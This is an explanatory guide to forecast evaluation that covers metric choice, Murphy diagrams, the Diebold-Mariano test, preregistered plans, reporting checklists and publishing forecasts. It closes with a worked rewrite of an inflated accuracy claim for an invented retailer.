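A tutorial for the Python package `scores` shows that a single average can hide large differences between forecasts. It generates 1,000 rainfall amounts of up to 50 mm and two sets of forecasts, one that tends to be too low and one that tends to be too high. Their MSEs are almost identical, at 5.40 and 5.38. Under a metric that also rewards forecasting the mean but gives more weight to heavy rain, their scores are 67.8 and 114.5. The gap arises because the forecasts that are too high do far worse at high thresholds, as the Murphy diagram shows.

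**Choosing a metric when curves cross.** Gneiting accepted that evaluators could ask for a forecast either by naming a functional or by disclosing the metric. Patton argues that naming the functional is not enough, because forecasters with imperfect models need to know which errors matter most. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) adds that evaluators should fix the metric before looking at the data, so that nobody can choose one that favours a particular forecaster.

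Ehm and colleagues agree that evaluators should disclose the metric when they pay forecasters. But they recommend Murphy diagrams for cases like a national weather service, which has many kinds of users and doesn't know their costs. This seems right for general AI benchmarks too, since a retailer and a power company will act on different thresholds. A company with one known decision should score forecasts on that decision.

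### The Diebold-Mariano test

A gap between two curves, or between two average scores, may be due to luck. The usual check is a test that Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed for any error metric. For each case $t$, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's to get a difference $d_t$. The test asks whether the average difference $\bar d$ over $n$ cases is further from zero than chance would explain if the two models had the same expected score:

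$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\right)}}.$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. In a large sample, a test statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The differences $d_t$ are differences in one score, so two models can differ significantly on MAE and not on MSE, or even differ significantly in opposite directions on the two. Islam and Mohammed found that LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method, had a better average RMSSE than their live system's baseline (0.908 versus 1.090). But when they ran the Diebold-Mariano test on absolute errors pooled over all customers, LightGBM was significantly worse.

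**More errors make smaller gaps significant.** If the average difference in error between two models is 0.1, the standard deviation of the differences is 1 and the cases are independent, the test statistic is 1 with 100 cases and 10 with 10,000. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) pooled the errors from every forecast step and got statistics of up to 251. The paper treats these as signs of a large effect and not as precise evidence, because its forecast periods overlap.

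**Neighbouring errors are rarely independent.** A model that misses a heatwave will probably be wrong for several days in a row, and 28-day forecasts issued on consecutive days share 27 days of outcomes. The $\gamma_k$ terms correct for this. If the correlation between differences is 0.5 one step apart and halves with each further step, 300 cases provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

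Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, showed that even with the correction, the test finds real differences less often as dependence increases. Beyond a certain point, it has no power to detect them and also reports differences that don't exist.

The $\gamma_k$ terms also don't account for dependence between series, such as when a recession hits thousands of customers in the same month. Islam and Mohammed checked for this by averaging the differences over all customers within each calendar month and rerunning the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the baseline were still significantly better. This check takes little computation, and any evaluator who pools many series should run it.

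*Lift Out, Kick In* (2026) takes a similar approach. It averages the errors for each forecast origin, the date on which a forecast starts, before testing its model, Loki, against the strongest rival on each dataset:

| Dataset | Reduction in MAE | Forecast origins | Origins where Loki won | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | 3.0% | 178 | 80% | 0.010 |
| TaxiBJ | 5.3% | 20 | 80% | 0.20 |
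| Seoul Bike | 2.2% | 73 | 59% | 0.85 |
| M5 | 6.0% | 1 | n/a | n/a |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. The 3.0% gain is significant but the 5.3% gain is not, largely because it was measured on only 20 forecast origins. M5 had only one origin, so the test could not be run.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two kinds of neural network with a naive forecast of the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days. The naive forecast had the lower squared error in both comparisons, but neither difference was significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper concludes that the test period was too short to show a meaningful difference.

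Ehm and colleagues use the Diebold-Mariano test to draw a 95% confidence band around the difference between two curves in a Murphy diagram. They compared two surveys of US inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, but the band included zero everywhere, so the crossing of the curves could be noise. For the probability of a recession, the professionals' curve was lower than a statistical model's at every threshold, but the band excluded zero only at low ones.

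Each band covers one threshold at a time, so if an evaluator checks hundreds of thresholds, a few bands may exclude zero by chance. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) presents a test that covers a family of metrics at once, including those plotted in a Murphy diagram.

An evaluator who has drawn the diagram and run the test can use this table to decide what to say about two models:

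| Finding | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One curve is never higher, and the gap is larger than the noise at the thresholds that matter | The ranking holds on this data under every metric consistent for the functional | Name the winner |
| The curves cross, and the gaps on both sides are larger than the noise | Each model is better for some decisions | Choose by the thresholds the user faces, or publish the diagram |
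| The gap is within the noise | The data can't separate the models | Name no winner, don't call the models equal, and collect more independent outcomes |

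## Reporting results so that readers can judge them

A reader who sees only a winning score can't tell whether the model forecasts better or whether its developers matched their forecast to the metric. An evaluator can remove most of that doubt by reporting ten short entries. The table lists them in the order the choices come up, with answers an invented retailer might give after testing a new sales model against its current method.

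| Step | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The functional, and the decision that needs it | The mean, because the forecasts feed a budget |
| 2 | The primary metric, and when the forecasters learned of it | RMSSE, announced four weeks before scoring |
| 3 | Each model's training loss | New model: log score; current method: squared error |
| 4 | How each point forecast came out of its distribution | Mean of 1,000 simulated values; the current method outputs a mean |
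| 5 | The rule for zeros and missing values | Weeks without sales stay in; weeks when a shop was closed drop out for every model |
| 6 | The aggregation rule | RMSSE for each product, then the plain average over 5,000 products |
| 7 | The trivial baselines | Zero, and the mean of past sales |
| 8 | The bias | Total forecast minus total sales, as a share of sales |
| 9 | The uncertainty, and the unit of resampling | 95% interval from resampling the 26 test weeks |
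| 10 | The files that others need to rescore the models | Simulated values, outcomes and scoring script |

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a 13-item checklist for machine learning in general. Like the checklist here, it covers zeros, aggregation, intervals and a file of predictions, and it also includes a plot of the errors.

### Writing the plan before the forecasts exist

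The functional and the metric belong in a dated plan. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, for example, Nicolaysen (2026) compared three foundation models with two older methods on the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) in nine Nordic price zones. The plan specified MAPE as the loss, the analysis code, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Nicolaysen recorded a fingerprint of the files on the Bitcoin blockchain so that outsiders can check the date, and logged twelve deviations from the plan.

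Only 14 forecast dates came after the release of the newest model, so the smallest detectable difference was 2.99 percentage points of MAPE. The foundation models did 0.73 to 1.33 points better than the older methods. Four of the six comparisons had p-values below 0.05, but Nicolaysen followed the planned rule and reported all six as "not determined". That rule was probably too strict, because Nicolaysen had estimated the noise from the gap between the two older methods, and in one comparison the measured noise was less than a tenth of that estimate. But 14 overlapping forecasts are too few to measure noise well. The paper prints the p-values beside the verdicts, so readers can disagree.

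An evaluator's own record of when its files or plan were fixed is weaker evidence than an outside registration. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) published hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files, but notes that these show "files are unchanged, not when they were frozen". *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limitation for its own plan, which had no outside registration. *TS-Arena* (2025), a live forecasting platform, avoids the problem by accepting only forecasts that arrive before the first outcome exists.

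The plan should also say what counts as a win. Ebrahim and colleagues listed five hypotheses before testing TimesFM-3 but set no rules for judging them, so the verdicts were a matter of judgement. None of the five held without qualification. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) decided in advance that a model would count as beating a forecast of no change only if its MAE was at least 0.5% lower, with a 95% interval entirely on the better side. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market passed.

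The electricity-price study went further by committing in advance to how it would report one possible result. If most of an improvement came from times without any notices to read, the paper had to state that the notices' content couldn't explain it.

### From a model's output to its score

Upadhyay lists the exact operation that produced each model's point forecast. When a model received minute-by-minute returns, its forecast for the next half hour was the sum of 30 medians, which generally isn't the median of the sum. The paper discloses this and attributes it to the models outputting separate quantiles for each minute.

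Nicolaysen scored the foundation models' medians on MAPE, but the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is below the median. The mismatch is small here. If the errors were lognormal, the best forecast for MAPE would be about 0.6% below the median at the average MAPE of 6%, and about 4% below it in the Swedish zone where MAPE was around 15%. Readers can correct for this because the published files contain 21 quantiles for each foundation-model forecast.

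*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) discloses that a script read the wrong dimension of Chronos-2's output, which gave a MASE of 6.8 instead of 0.72. A column of baseline scores would make an error that large easy to spot.

Sikder and Pillutla want every leaderboard entry to disclose five settings:

- the amount of history that the model actually received
- the rule for combining scores
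- the number and spacing of the test windows
- any rescaling of the inputs
- the number of simulated futures, and which summary of them the evaluator scored

They measured the effect of two of these. Toto, an open model, had a 5.5% higher error when they scored a single point forecast per series instead of the median of 256 samples. Cutting the history to 512 past values raised the errors of Toto and TimesFM-2.5 by about 15%, while the top ten of GIFT-Eval spanned 11.8% on the same tasks. The intervals around those increases start near 4%, so the true effect could be much smaller. Evaluation software already sets three of the five, so a leaderboard could record them automatically.

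Reports need to state how they handled zeros and missing data, because the error formulas don't specify this. Nicolaysen used MAPE and left out hours in which the outcome was practically zero. Missing data were a bigger problem. In one Norwegian zone, the existing software had filled in missing values for 54.5% of the hours in the recent test, and forecasts were scored against those values as if they were real outcomes. Nicolaysen therefore repeated the tests on the six zones without gaps and reported both sets of results. In another zone, the series was exactly 24.0 throughout the test, so five of the six methods had zero error and the zone could not help rank them.

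Readers need to know which loss each p-value tests, and Upadhyay gives a table showing this. The paper's headline results use absolute error, but its Diebold-Mariano tests on returns use squared error, so those p-values can't support a claim about mean absolute error.

### Publishing forecasts as well as scores

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the loss of every model on every series, so others can apply a different significance test without rerunning anything. Publishing the forecasts also lets readers compute a different error metric, which they often can't do from reported scores. For example, they can't calculate RMSSE from a table of MASE values.

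Readers can do the most with full distributions, because they can extract a different summary from them. *Coherence is not enough* (2026), for example, takes both a mean and a 0.8 quantile from one distribution of regional demand. Perez-Diaz and colleagues show that simulated futures can be converted to quantiles or a single number without further assumptions, but converting back requires assumptions about how the days vary together. Evaluators who can store simulated futures should therefore publish them.

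Saved forecasts also make a study easy to audit. For Upadhyay's study, a separate AI coding agent wrote its own scoring code, recomputed every headline table from the saved forecasts and found no critical problems. It found four issues that the paper then disclosed, including that nobody had kept the earlier versions of the plan.

### Reporting several metrics

Several metrics show more than one does, but they also give a developer more chances to win by luck. With ten independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false win is about 40%. Three rules limit this:

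1. Fix the primary metric in the plan and base the verdict on it.
2. Show every metric that the plan names, over the same cases and in the same table, and label any later addition.
3. Explain each disagreement before drawing a conclusion from it.

*Reading the Room with AI* (2026) follows the second rule for its extra analyses. It specified each analysis before generating the forecasts, labelled it as an addition, and reported it "whatever it gave".

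Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report MASE, sMAPE, a quantile loss, and the share of outcomes that fell inside each model's 80% interval. They use four measures because rankings depend on the measure, and a paper with only one "has made a choice it usually does not defend". On two sets of Wikipedia traffic data, an automatic exponential-smoothing method had poor but finite point errors and a quantile loss of around 10<sup>14</sup>, a failure that MASE had hidden. The interval results showed that all the pretrained models were overconfident on average, while the automatic classical methods were too cautious.

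When metrics rank models differently, an evaluator can first rescore each model using the functional that each metric rewards, such as the median for MAE and the mean for RMSE. If the rankings still differ, the evaluator can compare the models' biases, since a model that forecasts too low can win on MAE and lose on RMSE. Any remaining disagreement often comes from the tails. The evaluator can check whether a few cases with the largest squared errors decide the ranking, or draw a Murphy diagram to see at which thresholds each model is better.

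Upadhyay's appendix is a good example of how to present results. For each of ten tests, it gives the question, the result, and what the test can't show. One test used forecasts of how much prices will swing. A foundation model beat a standard benchmark by 2.9% on QLIKE and so passed the rule in the plan. The paper reports this pass, but also that a simple moving average of past squared returns, already part of the model's input, beat the benchmark by 4.5%.

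### Rewriting an inflated claim

Suppose the developer of the retailer's new model announces: "Our model cuts forecast error by 25%." These are the invented results behind the announcement, with the lowest error in each of the two metric columns in bold:

| Forecast | RMSSE | MASE | Total forecast minus total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, mean | **0.78** | 0.97 | −1% |
| New model, median | 0.82 | 0.75 | −55% |
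| Current method | 0.80 | 1.00 | +2% |
| Mean of past sales | 0.81 | 1.01 | −3% |
| Zero every time | 0.92 | **0.73** | −100% |

The 25% is arithmetically correct, since 0.75 is 25% below 1.00. But it compares the new model's median with the current method's mean on a metric that rewards the median, and a forecast of zero does better still. An honest version would read:

> In a test on 5,000 products over 26 weeks, the new model's mean forecasts had a 2.5% lower RMSSE than the current method's (0.78 against 0.80; 95% interval for the reduction, 0.4% to 4.6%). Before the test, we chose RMSSE because the forecasts are used in a budget. The model's median forecasts had a 25% lower MASE, but they added up to less than half of actual sales, and forecasting zero for every product had an even lower MASE. All forecasts are available for download.

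If there is room for only one sentence, the developer should keep the one with the 2.5% figure. It includes the metric, the kind of forecast and the rival, and it describes the forecasts the retailer would use.

### Questions for the reader

Readers can work through this table from top to bottom. For most claims, the answers to the early questions are in the accompanying results tables, if they are reported at all.

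| Sign of a metric-made result | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| "25% less error", with no metric named | Which error, and which forecast does that metric reward? |
| No trivial forecast among the rivals | What would zero, the past mean or the last value have scored? |
| Only the winner trained on the scoring metric | How do the rivals score with a summary that suits the metric? |
| A win on MAE or MASE with lopsided outcomes | Do the forecasts add up to roughly the actual total? |
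| MAPE or sMAPE on small numbers | How many outcomes were near zero, and how did the evaluator treat them? |
| A very high correlation, or a plot that follows the data closely | How does repeating the last value do on the same test? |
| An unusual metric | Did the evaluator choose it before seeing any results? |
| One average over very different series | Does the win survive another average, or the loss of one series? |
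| No interval, or test periods that overlap | How many independent periods are there, and which loss does the p-value test? |
| No published forecasts | Could an outsider rescore the models on a different metric? |

High correlations deserve particular suspicion. Every model that Upadhyay tested had a correlation of at least 0.9996 between forecast and actual price levels, because each forecast started from the current price. For the Nasdaq future half an hour ahead, a forecast of no change had a correlation of 0.99991, and no model did better.

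Line plots of forecasts and outcomes over time can also mislead readers. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* explains that a forecast that repeats the last value produces the actual curve shifted one step to the right. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves and miss the vertical gap, which is the error. A scatter plot of forecasts against outcomes avoids this problem.

A claim may be true even if some of these questions go unanswered. The questions are also worth asking about a model that lost, because it may have made a good forecast of a quantity that the metric didn't reward.

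### What this costs, and what to do first

Producing the forecasts usually takes little computing. Nicolaysen ran everything on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. At the speeds in the paper, all three foundation models together would take about 18 minutes to forecast 375 dates and nine zones. One model's 21 quantiles for every hour come to about 6.8 million numbers, or 27 megabytes at four bytes each. Simulated futures take far more space, and large models need more computing.

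The larger burden of committing to a plan in advance is the time it takes and the flexibility it removes, because plans often turn out to be wrong. Upadhyay planned to add weak artificial signals to the data to see which models could find them, but had to add stronger ones because even a forecaster that knew the signal failed to detect it. The electricity-price study went through 44 dated amendments before its final freeze. An amendment does little harm if the evaluator dates it, explains it and makes it before seeing the test results.

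Some data can't be published. Nicolaysen released the derived series instead of redistributing the raw electricity data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi released scripts that download the data from the original publishers. A retailer with confidential sales figures could at least let an outside auditor rescore the forecasts.

An evaluator who is short of time should start with the steps that can't be done later. Before scoring, they should record the functional and the primary metric, for which one dated email is enough. They should also save every forecast with its distribution, because the model may change or disappear before anyone runs it again.

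The next things to report are the trivial baselines, a second point summary from the same model and the total bias. These take a few lines of code and would have exposed the problem with the 25% claim. The interval should follow, before anyone announces a winner. Murphy diagrams, further metrics and other ways of averaging can wait, since anyone with the saved forecasts and outcomes can add them.
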